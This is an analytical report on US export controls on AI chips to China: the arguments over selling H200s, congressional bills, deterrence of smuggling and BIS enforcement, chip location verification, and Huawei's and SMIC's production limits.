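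Sales can preserve Chinese dependence on US chips only if Beijing lets companies buy them. The H20 was legal to sell from July 2025, but Chinese officials stopped most of the trade within weeks. They seem to have understood the strategy and rejected it. Dependence also has limited value unless Washington is willing to cut off supply at some point, which many supporters of sales oppose. If dependence is the goal, renting out computing power achieves it better, because Chinese developers keep writing software for Nvidia's chips but lose access to them when the contract ends.

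Another argument for selling to China, that the revenue pays for American research, is weak as long as Nvidia can sell every chip it gets made. Under those conditions, selling to China mostly changes who the customer is. Chinese revenue was once substantial, with China and Hong Kong providing about $17 billion of Nvidia's $130 billion in the year to January 2025. The argument will be stronger if supply catches up with demand, and it is also stronger for H200s that have already been made and that no American customer wants.

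Legal sales might also reduce smuggling, as supporters expect, but not of Blackwell chips, which smugglers increasingly deliver and the US government will not license. The 40,000 licensed H200s are too few to test the claim properly, and the alleged schemes behind the largest shipments mostly predate those licenses.

Finally, sales might weaken China's incentive to build its own chips. A Chinese company that can buy an H200 has less reason to put up with Huawei's software, and Huawei learns less with fewer demanding customers. This would matter a great deal if Huawei were short of buyers, but it is currently short of manufacturing capacity and can probably sell nearly everything it makes. A licensed H200 therefore adds to China's total chip supply without taking much away from Huawei. Beijing can also preserve demand for domestic chips by restricting imports, as it has done.

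Another problem with the case for selling is the number of chips required. To keep Chinese developers dependent or put smugglers out of business, Nvidia would have to sell China several hundred thousand chips a year. Sales of that size would narrow the American lead in computing power, as Rhodium Group's permissive scenario also suggests. Supporters who think the lead matters little can accept this, but those who want both a large lead and a dependent China have to explain how many chips would achieve both.

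### What the AI Overwatch Act would change

The AI Overwatch Act would move some of these decisions from the president to Congress. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced it days after Trump announced the H200 policy. The committee approved it by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026, and negotiators put it into the defence bill in December 2026.

The committee's version would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China. For less powerful chips that still need a licence, such as the H200, it would adopt the procedure Congress uses for foreign arms sales. The administration would have to notify the responsible House and Senate committees before it issued a licence. Congress would then have 30 days to pass a joint resolution blocking the licence.

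The review gives Congress little power to block a sale, because the president can veto a joint resolution and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Congress has never blocked an arms sale this way. Disclosure would have more practical effect, since members would learn who was buying and how many chips they wanted before the shipment left. Nvidia and its customers might drop an application they would not want to defend in public.

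The bar on Blackwells would have more force because the president could not lift it in a trade negotiation. In August 2025, Trump said he might allow China a weakened version of Blackwell. Congress's definition of the class matters because Nvidia has already redesigned its chips twice to fit under new thresholds and would have good reason to do so again. A performance limit would be harder to get around than a ban on named products, particularly if it covered memory as well as calculation speed.

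Neither the bar nor the review would affect ByteDance's rentals in the United States, where it can already use Blackwells legally.

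## Who enforces the rules, and whether enforcement deters

Restrictions on sales, rentals and repairs work only if most companies obey them, because BIS cannot follow every server after it leaves the factory. A broker tempted to break the rules has to weigh the profit against the risk of punishment. In its simplest form, smuggling pays when

(1 − p)G > pF

where p is the chance that the authorities catch and punish the smuggler, G is the gain if the deal succeeds and F is the penalty if it fails.

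The broker in the earlier example sold 4,800 smuggled chips for $50 million more than their list price. If the chance of punishment is 25 percent, the left side of the formula is three-quarters of $50 million, or $37.5 million. A quarter of the penalty has to exceed that, so the penalty has to exceed $150 million.

| Chance of punishment | Penalty needed to deter a $50 million gain |
|---|---|
| 5% | over $950 million |
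| 10% | over $450 million |
| 25% | over $150 million |
| 50% | over $50 million |

When punishment is unlikely, doubling the chance of it deters slightly more than doubling the penalty. BIS can also generally fine an offender only up to twice the value of the transaction, which would be $460 million for the broker's $230 million sale. A fine that size would just about deter the broker if the chance of punishment were 10 percent, but only if BIS could collect it, and a front company with a rented office and no savings could not pay. Prison is a more serious threat to individuals. US law allows up to 20 years for deliberate violations, but this matters little to someone who lives in China and plans to stay there.

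### Finding chips is not the same as punishing smugglers

Epoch AI's detection rate of about 25 percent is too high to use as p. A case reported in a newspaper leads to a prison sentence only if investigators can identify the people responsible, prosecutors have evidence that will stand up in court, and the police can arrest the suspects.

If investigators find a quarter of the chips, prosecutors bring charges over half of those, and half of the accused appear in court, the chance of punishment is about 6 percent. Deterring a $50 million gain would then take a $750 million penalty. These proportions are invented, but a drop of this kind is realistic. For example, Megaspeed's missing chips are on Epoch's list, but prosecutors have not charged the company. In the Supermicro case, one of the three men charged in March 2026 is still at large.

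Repeat offenders are more likely to be punished. Someone who makes ten deals, each with a separate 6 percent risk of punishment, has nearly a 50 percent chance of being punished for at least one. Investigators who catch this person can also look for the earlier deals.

Punishment is also slow. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) quotes a defence lawyer, David Rybicki, who expects cases now under investigation to take several years to produce charges. The government normally has five years to bring a case. David Peters, a BIS assistant secretary, has publicly supported extending this to ten, according to Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*. A longer limit would make punishment more likely, but it would not recover the chips, and an AI chip is past most of its useful life after five years.

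Deterrence depends on the risk that smugglers think they are taking. Gerut describes messages from a case in which prosecutors accuse three men in the United States of trying to sell Nvidia servers to China through sham buyers in Thailand. One of them, Stanley Yi Zheng, allegedly told a partner to delete every reference to China from a sales pitch. When the partner replied that they had already shared those details with others, Zheng wrote that "no one can hold it as evidence against us". He was wrong, but he evidently thought at the time that the risk was small.

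### How much BIS can do

The head of BIS thinks it has too few people for the job. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that its enforcement resources were "spread too thin" and that the enforcement unit should be "orders of magnitude larger". He asked for considerably less than that:

| BIS enforcement unit | Fiscal year 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
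| Budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Positions | 299 | 669 |
| Officials abroad | 25 | 65 |

The same unit also has to stop aircraft parts from reaching Iran and electronics from reaching Russian missile factories. Its annual budget is about 5 percent of the value of the servers in the Supermicro case. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had probably made $140 million in three reported cases, which is more than the unit now gets in a year.

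The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) reports that its average enforcement agent handles 26 cases and 19 leads, and that this is far above the load at comparable agencies. The bureau has a reason to stress its workload when asking for money, but the figure is plausible. A single scheme that uses shell companies in four countries can occupy several agents for years.

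BIS has increased its overseas staff from 12 export control officers in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025), to 25 enforcement officials a year later, by Kessler's count, though the two job descriptions may not match exactly. These officials visit foreign buyers to check whether American goods are where they should be. They need the host government's permission, and they have to be able to recognise a fake server.

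Congress has given BIS more money, but less than it requested. For fiscal year 2026, BIS asked for $303 million and 830 positions agency-wide, and it received $235 million. Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027* reports that it then asked for $450 million for the following year. That request includes 290 more enforcement agents, which would more than double the enforcement staff and could plausibly double the chance of punishment. If that chance is now around 5 percent, the gain in deterrence would be large for an agency whose budget would still be less than the value of one big smuggling operation.

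GAO, the auditor that works for Congress, found that BIS's funded positions rose from 403 in 2013 to 585 in 2024, but funded positions can be vacant. Much of the later money went to enforcing controls on Russia and to a new office for telecommunications supply chains. GAO also found that BIS had last planned its workforce as a whole in 2016. Since then, BIS has suffered "massive staff departures", according to the CSIS analysis by Benson and Linafelter. These departures affect negotiations most directly, but agents also rely on experienced engineers to decide whether a particular machine needed a licence.

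The government's priorities also affect the odds. In CyberScoop's *We're only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling iceberg*, Jack Burnham, an analyst at a Washington think tank that favours tougher controls, urged the administration not to drop prosecutions in return for trade concessions from Beijing. There is no public evidence that it has done so. But Washington suspended the affiliates rule as part of a trade truce, so a smuggler might reasonably hope to have charges dropped in a similar deal.

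Paying informants is an inexpensive way to raise p, the chance that a violator is caught. CNAS recommends copying the Securities and Exchange Commission's scheme, which gives whistleblowers between 10 and 30 percent of the penalty. On a $252 million fine, that would be $25 million to $76 million, probably more than most employees could earn by keeping quiet. An insider's letter exposed the Toshiba Machine affair, and large chip-smuggling schemes also need many people to keep a secret.

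### What companies have paid

In February 2026, the American toolmaker Applied Materials agreed to pay a $252 million fine for sending ion implanters, machines that embed charged atoms in a wafer, to the Chinese foundry SMIC. After the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020, Applied Materials shipped parts of the machines to its South Korean subsidiary, which assembled them and sent them on to China without a licence. BIS counted 56 shipments or attempted shipments between November 2020 and July 2022, worth about $126 million.

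Applied Materials' penalty was twice the value of the goods, the most the law allows, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026). The fine was much larger than the roughly $59 million the company would have made on the machines at its gross margin of about 47 percent in those years. Even if the company kept that profit, the expected fine would have exceeded it as long as the chance of punishment was above about 24 percent. Below that, a company that cared only about money would have shipped.

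Applied Materials may have misread the rules rather than knowingly risked breaking them. The fine was less than 1 percent of its annual revenue of about $28 billion. Managers at other companies may take more notice that, according to the settlement announcement, the compliance staff and senior executives responsible no longer work at the company.

Cadence, the chip design software company, paid a larger penalty relative to its sales. It sold about $45 million of products to a Chinese military university and, in July 2025, agreed to pay BIS $95 million. Fines and forfeitures to the Justice Department brought the total to about $140 million, roughly three times the value of the sales. Cadence also pleaded guilty to a crime. The university is the kind of buyer the controls are meant to stop, because US officials believe it uses American technology in supercomputers that simulate nuclear explosions.

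Kessler told Congress that BIS's penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. That comparison exaggerates the increase because 2024 was an unusually quiet year. In 2023, the disk-drive maker Seagate alone agreed to pay $300 million for sales to Huawei. Because there are so few large cases, annual totals are a poor measure of how likely an offender is to be punished.

BIS can cut off a company's supplies or its right to export, which is a much harsher penalty than any fine. In April 2018 it barred American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company that had broken an earlier settlement, and within weeks ZTE stopped most of its business. President Trump then had the ban lifted in exchange for $1 billion and new management. Such penalties would deter almost any company, but the threat is hard to believe when the offender is an American company that the government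 depends on, such as Nvidia.

### What sellers have to know

Sellers are well placed to notice suspicious orders before the goods leave. Their legal duty depends largely on what they know, but BIS tells exporters not to "self-blind" by avoiding questions that might turn up bad news. In May 2025 it published warning signs for AI chip orders, such as a buyer founded after the October 2022 controls or a data centre without enough electricity for the servers it has ordered. A seller that notices a warning sign is supposed to resolve it before shipping.

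These checks can work. In the case involving Zheng, Gerut reports that the group tried to buy 750 servers for $170 million in October 2023, but one company's compliance controls blocked the order. A later order for 500 servers also failed. If the allegations are true, the checks stopped two orders totaling thousands of chips, years before prosecutors charged anyone. But one careful company is not enough, because the group could try again with another seller.

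Nvidia's public position on chip smuggling has changed. In May 2025, Jensen Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and argued that the company's latest systems, which weigh nearly two tons, were hard to smuggle. On 3 December 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", as Mollman reported.

Huang's defence is that Nvidia did not know which customers were involved in diverting chips. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he wrote that he believed Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer it thought was sending them on to China or would do so. This claim is narrower than the one he made in 2025, and could be true even if Nvidia's customers smuggled hundreds of thousands of chips. Hanson similarly argues that a later finding of diversion would not necessarily contradict Huang's statement that he did not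 believe Megaspeed was diverting chips.

Huang told senators that Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, after inspections of its data centres. He said Megaspeed had seemed unwilling to let Nvidia look at "some of the boxes". Stopping was the right response to a warning sign, but it came only weeks after Huang had said there was no evidence of diversion. When Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of misleading the public, he replied that his earlier statements were "not a lie" and reflected what he believed. That belief may not be enough in law, because a company can legally have knowledge of something without being certain of it.

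Huang's defence would be much weaker if officials had warned Nvidia about Megaspeed while it was still shipping to that company. A Republican senator has demanded letters from the Commerce Department that would show what officials told Nvidia (Gioino, 2026, *Troubling and potentially telling*). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, also demanded that Nvidia preserve all its records on the matter (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

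Nvidia has announced two new posts, chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and a board committee on national security and export controls. Its chief security officer will report directly to Jensen Huang, the chief executive. Nvidia also says it does not service or support smuggled systems. Huang told the Senate that no company could stop smuggling alone, which is fair, since Nvidia often sells to a server builder rather than the final user.

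While Nvidia can sell every chip it gets made, it loses very little by turning away a questionable customer, because another buyer will take the chips. A server builder or distributor that might lose a $500 million order to a rival is probably more tempted to make the sale.

### How to check where a chip is

A seller or government could learn about missing chips much sooner if the chips themselves gave evidence of their location. The leading proposal for location verification relies on the speed of light. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the server measures how long this takes. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond and the signal has to go both ways, so

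maximum distance = 150 km × round-trip time in milliseconds

If a server in Singapore gets a valid response from a chip after 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. The nearest part of mainland China is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip cannot be in China. The real distance will be shorter than 600 kilometres, because light moves about a third more slowly in optical fibre and cables rarely run straight.

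A slow reply is much weaker evidence of a chip's location than a fast one. A delay of 40 milliseconds might mean that the chip is in Shenzhen, or that it is in Johor on a congested network. The method can therefore show that a chip is near a server but not that it is far from one. It also needs servers in the right places. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a chip would have to reply to a server there within about a millisecond to show that it is not in China.

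Cheating the location check is difficult but possible. A smuggler cannot make a distant chip look close by routing its response through a computer in Singapore, because the detour only adds delay. The smuggler would have to extract the chip's secret key and put it in a device near the server that runs the check. A well-funded laboratory might manage this for one chip, but each chip has its own key, so doing it for 50,000 would be a very large job. The dummy servers in the Supermicro case would not have passed the check, because they had no chips to sign a response.

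Smugglers have the simpler option of disconnecting the chip from the internet. The server would then get no response, which wouldn't show where the chip went but would identify the buyer who can no longer account for it. The method's main value is probably that it would reveal missing chips within weeks, rather than the years it takes now, and so raise the risk for whoever signed the order. Chips in storage or under repair would cause false alarms. But Nvidia and its critics would not have spent a year arguing over 50,000 of Megaspeed's chips if each chip could have responded to the server once it was plugged in.

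Location checks would not detect users in China who rent chips abroad, since a chip in Malaysia reports the same location whether its user is in Kuala Lumpur or Beijing. They would also miss chips already in China and older chips that cannot run the software.

CNAS argued in 2025 that BIS could begin requiring periodic proof of location as a condition of its export licences without a new law.

### Objections to location checks

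Critics worry first about security. Software that responds to an outside server gives hackers another way in, and some operators keep their most sensitive machines off the internet. Foreign buyers may also distrust a chip that reports to an American company. China's internet regulator has already alleged that the H20 contains hidden tracking functions, and an American tracking requirement would make such claims easier to believe elsewhere. But a signed random number contains nothing about the customer's work, so designers could keep the check separate from the rest of the system. Inspections could replace the check at isolated data centres.

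The privacy objection is stronger against a central register than against the signal. A list of who uses every advanced chip, and where, would reveal much about companies' plans and some governments' secrets. Some countries also restrict what data can leave their territory.

The industry's claim that chip tracking may be infeasible now looks weaker. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements in a proposed law "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the bill, has since said that Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests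 for comment. But Nvidia's own products support Foster's account.

Nvidia calls its tracking software Fleet Intelligence, and Huang told the Senate that the company had already deployed it to help detect smuggling. When Reuters first reported on the technology in December 2025, it described optional software that would estimate a chip's location partly from the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers. This is essentially the method the industry association called untested. An honest cloud company might install the software to keep track of its equipment, but a smuggler would not unless Nvidia made installation a condition of sale.

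Nobody has published a good estimate of what the Chip Security Act would cost. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the government would spend $12 million through 2031, enough for ten more BIS employees, and that companies would spend less than $214 million a year handing over information. The figure for companies leaves out the cost of developing and running the location checks, because the office does not count conditions attached to an export licence as a new legal burden.

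### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act is one of the three chip measures in the negotiated defence bill. In June, Huizenga (2026) offered a version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, that gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced data centre chips that go to or move within foreign countries. The mechanism must allow reliable checks on whether someone has illegally diverted the chip.

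Supporters often describe the bill as a tracking law, but tracking is only one of the options. The department could choose:

- regular inspections or inventories at the buyer's site
- regular statements from an American company, or another that the department trusts, that it still controls all the chips
- location checks by signal delay, using what the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) calls a "trusted, landmark server"

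The department could also set different requirements for different countries and buyers, and keep a record of each chip's location and user. The June text does not direct it to require remote off switches, software that disables a chip outside an approved area, or physical changes to the hardware. Omitting these requirements addresses some of the security objections, but it also means that a smuggled chip would keep working.

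The bill has become weaker over time. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems with the Chip Security Act*, notes that the May 2025 version gave the department 180 days to impose the requirement, rather than a year. The committee version of March 2026 said the final rule must require companies to report chips that fail a check or show signs of tampering. By June, the text said only that the rule "may" require this. Without such reports, BIS might never learn about the missing chips, and most of the deterrent benefit would be lost.

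Rehman, a blogger who disclaims legal expertise, also objects that "periodic" inspections need not be surprise inspections, so a company would have time to prepare. The Supermicro indictment supports this objection, since the conspirators allegedly had thousands of replicas ready for auditors.

The department could also waive the requirements, after giving Congress 30 days' notice, if it found that they unduly burdened American competitiveness and if other conditions were met. If the law took effect on 31 December 2026 with the June timetable, the rule would be due by the end of 2027. The rule would not apply to chips already abroad unless their owners legally moved them again.

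### What transit countries can do

American agents must rely on local governments to arrest a broker in Singapore, open a container at a Malaysian port or seize a Bangkok company's bank records. Those governments act under their own laws, which do not usually make it a crime to break an American export rule.

Singapore has dealt with this by prosecuting fraud. In February 2025 it charged three men with lying to server suppliers about where the machines would end up, in a case involving $390 million of transactions. One of them, the chief executive of the cloud company Aperia, is pleading not guilty. Fraud carries up to 20 years in prison in Singapore, as much as an export offence does in the United States, and the accused live within the court's jurisdiction. But fraud requires a victim, so if the seller's employees had helped plan the diversion, as American prosecutors allege happened at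 Supermicro, the defence could argue that nobody had deceived the company.

Malaysia can stop the goods themselves. Since July 2025, anyone exporting American AI chips from Malaysia, or moving them through it, has needed a permit and has had to notify the authorities at least 30 days ahead. Customs officers can therefore hold a shipment that has no permit without proving that it is going to China. The rule depends on inspections, since a smuggler can declare a server as something else. The $12.2 million shipment that Malaysia intercepted in October 2026 shows that officers do sometimes inspect the cargo.

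Thailand has done less in public, though prosecutors say that several schemes used Thai buyers, real or invented. Its main law on strategic goods concerns weapons of mass destruction and does not easily cover commercial AI servers. Thai authorities do have information about buildings and electricity, and could have told BIS that a Bangkok company ordering servers that needed more than 100 megawatts had no site with enough power to run them. Since November 2026 most advanced chips going to Thailand have needed an American licence, so BIS can ask for proof of a power connection before it approves a sale.

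Taiwan matters to enforcement because its companies build many of the world's AI servers, so its investigators can question engineers and shipping clerks where the servers are made. It also has no extradition treaty with the United States, so a Taiwanese court may be the only one that can try a suspect who stays there. In its August 2026 case, Taiwan charged people over forged documents. It has since proposed criminal penalties for illegal chip exports, which could let prosecutors bring a case even when no documents were forged.

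None of these governments shares all of Washington's aims. Malaysia and Thailand want data-centre investment, and much of the demand for those data centres comes from Chinese customers. They have a clearer interest in avoiding American licensing requirements, so BIS can offer relief from those requirements to a country that enforces well. Tighter enforcement in Southeast Asia may also push smugglers elsewhere. In the alleged deal between Supermicro's co-founder and Megaspeed, the front company was in Japan, which is not on BIS's list of especially risky destinations.

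## China's own production and its power to retaliate

Even a well-enforced export control stops mattering once China can make good enough substitutes in large enough numbers, and Washington may abandon it sooner if Beijing can retaliate strongly enough. How soon China can replace American AI chips depends mostly on Huawei, whose Ascend chips are the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's, and on SMIC, the foundry that now makes most of them.

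### How much Huawei produces

Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips, nearly double its 2025 output, and Nvidia 5.9 million chips. The gap is far wider in computing power, where Huawei's output is about 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's is 23 million. That puts Huawei at less than 4 percent of Nvidia's output, or 6 percent at the most favourable end of Epoch's range. Still, Huawei's 2026 output would exceed the total computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025, on Epoch's median estimate.

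Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, does 8-bit calculations about half as fast as Nvidia's four-year-old H100. Tom's Hardware places one version of the 950 between the H100 and the H200, but that ranking may rely on 4-bit arithmetic, which those Nvidia chips do not support directly.

Specifications also overstate the performance of Huawei's chips, because its software is less mature and gets less work out of each chip. The Council on Foreign Relations cites DeepSeek researchers who found that the older Ascend 910C performs 60 percent as well as an H100. Epoch's conversion, which uses specifications, implies about 80 percent. If the same gap applied to all of Huawei's chips, the computing power it produces would be about a quarter lower than specifications imply.

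Huawei partly makes up for its weaker chips by linking more of them together. Its CloudMatrix system connects 384 chips, though it uses nearly four times as much power as a comparable Nvidia system. Linking more chips does not ease a shortage of them.

### Making chips without EUV

SMIC has no EUV machines, so it prints its finest layers with repeated DUV passes. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half the 224 million that TSMC's process for Nvidia's newest chips fits. Epoch expects SMIC to remain at the equivalent of 5 nanometres or coarser until at least the end of the decade.

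Repeated passes also ruin some chips. A design with 20 fine layers, each needing three passes instead of one, would require 40 extra passes. If each extra pass spoils 1 percent of the chips, only 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67 percent, remain usable.

Large chips suffer most from a dirty or difficult process, because each has more area for a defect to land on. A common approximation is

share of working dies = e^(−D × A)

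where a die is a single piece of silicon, D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the die's area. Epoch gives the example of a phone processor of 137 square millimetres, 70 percent of which work. The table applies the same defect rate to larger dies.

| Die | Area (mm²) | Share that work |
|---|---|---|
| Phone processor | 137 | 70% |
| Ascend 950 (two per chip) | about 400 | 35% |
| Ascend 910C (two per chip) | about 665 | 18% |
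| Near the largest size a machine can print | 800 | 12% |

The 70 percent is an assumption, so the other figures are only illustrative. But they explain why Huawei gave the 950 smaller dies than the 910C, even though it needed a faster chip.

Poor yields do not seem to be limiting Huawei's chip output at the moment. About 140 of the 950's dies fit on a wafer, and if 35 percent work, SMIC gets around 50 usable dies per wafer. Making the roughly 1.1 million 950s that Epoch expects in 2026 would then take fewer than 4,000 wafers a month. SemiAnalysis forecast in 2025 that SMIC would be able to process 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below in 2026. SMIC also has to make phone chips and serve other AI chip designers, but the gap is wide enough to leave a lot of room for error in these estimates.

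### The memory shortage

High-bandwidth memory is the tighter limit on production. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, and a smaller company, XMC, have only begun to produce it. Huawei has therefore divided its 2026 output between several kinds of memory. Epoch estimates the number of chips of each type. The computing power figures are based on counting each 950 as half an H100 and attributing the rest of the total to the 910C.

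| Chip | Memory | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | about 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 | about 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | about 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | about 40,000 |

More than two-fifths of Huawei's computing power in 2026 thus depends on foreign memory. The 950PR uses no HBM, but its slower memory suits only part of running a model, mainly processing the user's input, because generating the answer needs much faster memory.

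Even the estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM may be too high. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. Without those chips, Huawei's total would be about 14 percent lower.

The best recent evidence of a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes from Huawei. In early December it asked prospective buyers of a forthcoming chip, the Ascend 960DT, to find their own HBM, according to Peddie (2026), in *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM*. Huawei would be unlikely to ask this if it had a large supply. Its researchers plan to present a new design at a conference in February. The design's connection is twice as wide as that of HBM4, the latest standard.

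Epoch models what Huawei could make from 2026 to 2028 with Chinese HBM alone. It breaks Nvidia's advantage into two parts:

advantage in computing power = advantage in usable HBM × advantage in computing power per gigabyte

For 2026, this puts Nvidia's output of computing power at about 200 times Huawei's (73 × 2.7). By 2028, CXMT should be producing much more HBM, but Nvidia's chips will also have improved, so the ratio would be about 100 (11 × 9). Huawei would then make nearly a million H100-equivalents a year, compared with Nvidia's hundred million. Smuggling could raise Huawei's figure, but even smuggling in ten times the domestic supply of memory, at a cost of over $40 billion, would bring it to only 11 percent of Nvidia's.

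These forecasts depend on uncertain estimates of how fast CXMT will expand, but the gap is so large that moderate errors would not close it. Under much more favourable assumptions about Chinese memory, Epoch estimates that Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, still well below what it expects Nvidia to make in 2028. But even Huawei's present production could supply many military laboratories, so the gap is less reassuring for anyone worried mainly about weapons.

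### TSMC's chips and the memory stockpile

Huawei's recent output would have been much smaller without TSMC, which had stopped supplying it in 2020. Epoch reports that Huawei evaded the ban in 2024 by buying about $500 million of TSMC's 7-nanometre wafers through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that Epoch calls a shell company. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei. But a teardown of the 910C, Huawei's best chip in 2025, later found dies made by TSMC and memory from South Korea.

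By a rough calculation, the wafers TSMC sold to one customer with a false story could have supplied nearly all the 910B and 910C chips Huawei made between late 2024 and the end of 2025. At about $10,000 each, $500 million buys 50,000 wafers. Each has room for around 80 dies of the 910C's size, so if half worked, Huawei received 2 million usable dies. By Epoch's count, Huawei made about 300,000 of the single-die 910B and 610,000 of the two-die 910C in that period, which would have taken 1.9 million dies if a fifth were lost in packaging.

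Chinese companies also stockpiled high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Reports that Washington was considering HBM controls circulated for months before it imposed them, and Chinese buyers acquired about 13 million stacks in the last few months of 2024. Epoch assumes that 80 percent, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei. A 910C uses eight stacks and a 910B uses four, so the chips made through 2025 would have used about 7.6 million, including packaging losses. The remaining 2.8 million were enough for 280,000 more 910Cs in 2026, and memory smuggled in 2025 raised that number to 430,000.

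Epoch expects this stockpile to run out in 2026. Huawei's growth since 2024 is a poor guide to what it can do next, because part of that growth came from supplies it cannot easily replace. Because of the stockpile, the HBM control, which began around the start of 2025, has not yet had its full effect.

The United States has since made it harder for Chinese companies to use foreign foundries. In November 2026, it narrowed an exemption that had let some of them get advanced chips without a licence if an independent packaging or testing company confirmed that the chips fell outside the controls. Samsung and TSMC then told Chinese customers that they would stop some shipments pending American licences, according to *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단* (박, 2026). The affected Samsung customers include Baidu's AI chip business and ByteDance, though the number of chips involved is unconfirmed.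 The change also affects phone chips, which Washington will probably license, but a delay could still disrupt production.

### Progress in Chinese equipment

Chinese toolmakers are replacing foreign machines quickly at some steps of chipmaking and slowly at others. The Reuters report *China reportedly mandates 50% domestic equipment rule for chipmakers* (Daily Sabah, 2025) describes Naura testing its etching machines on SMIC's 7-nanometre line soon after factories began using them at 14 nanometres. Analysts told Reuters that China was about 50 percent self-sufficient in equipment for cleaning wafers and stripping off the light-sensitive film.

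Naura has also developed devices that hold a wafer in place, to replace worn ones in American machines that Lam Research could no longer service. Any future ban on repairs will do less damage wherever Chinese companies can copy the spare parts.

According to the same report, officials had for some months required chipmakers, under an unpublished rule, to buy at least half of the equipment for new capacity from Chinese companies. A chipmaker that wants approval for a new factory has to show its purchase tenders, and officials usually reject plans that fall short. They make allowances for advanced production lines, where Chinese machines are not yet good enough. The rule therefore affects older kinds of chipmaking most, where foreign companies can still sell freely.

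Li's *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (2026) reported in July that China had just begun producing its own immersion lithography machines. ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) relayed a report that the first would reach SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT that year. A month earlier, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had predicted that China would not make such machines on a commercial scale until the mid-2030s.

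The forecast may still prove right, because a few machines are not commercial scale. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, puts China's output at five machines a year and ASML's at 130. Chinese factories already have hundreds of imported DUV machines, so five more would raise their capacity by a percent or two if the new machines worked as well as ASML's. These machines matter mainly because Chinese engineers can now learn from faults on a working production line.

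Chinese EUV is further away. The Decoder describes a prototype in Shenzhen that former ASML engineers reportedly completed in early 2025 with second-hand parts. By August 2026 it had made no chips. In October, a Shanghai start-up showed a 15-watt EUV light source. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) estimates that the source is three to five years from mass production. ASML's sources produce several hundred watts. A weaker source takes longer to expose each wafer, so a machine with a 15-watt source would be far too slow for a commercial factory.

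Huawei hopes to get around its lithography problem by stacking one layer of circuits on another, a method it calls LogicFolding. China can still buy most of the machines for bonding the layers, because the export controls do not cover them. Besi, a Dutch company that leads in one type of bonding machine, made 45 percent of its sales in China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27 percent in the first half of the year. Huawei already uses the method in a phone chip, but does not plan to use it in an Ascend chip until 2030. Both layers have to work, so if only 12 percent of large dies work, fewer than 2 percent of randomly matched pairs will. Huawei could test the dies before bonding them, but would still throw most of them away.

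### Do the controls speed up self-sufficiency?

Jensen Huang and other critics argue that the controls defeat themselves by pushing China to build its own industry. This argument assumes that Chinese factories were neglecting domestic suppliers before the controls, and for equipment they seem to have been. A former Naura employee told Reuters that factories such as SMIC preferred American machines and "would not really give Chinese firms a chance" until the restrictions of 2023 forced them to.

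The history is mixed on whether the controls caused this change. Beijing set up the Big Fund, its main vehicle for investing in chips, in 2014 and published its Made in China 2025 industrial plan the following year. Both came before Washington's actions against ZTE and Huawei. The fund's second phase followed those actions in 2019, and the third, worth $49 billion, came in 2024. China would have subsidised chipmaking without the controls, though perhaps less generously. But the controls also brought Chinese toolmakers customers. Toolmakers improve their machines by seeing how they fail in a real factory, and a factory that can buy from Lam has little reason to test a Chinese supplier's unproven machines.

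The critics' argument also requires that customers and money produce working substitutes. They have done so in etching and cleaning, but in lithography and HBM a shortage of demand is no longer the problem. Huawei has more demand for its chips than it has memory to build them. Chinese factories have been unable to buy EUV machines since 2019 and would have bought a Chinese one at any time since, but demand alone could not provide the mirrors, light sources and years of experience needed to build it. State bodies placed a record 421 orders for Chinese lithography machines and parts in 2025, worth only about $120 million in total. The average order was under $300,000, so most must have been for parts.

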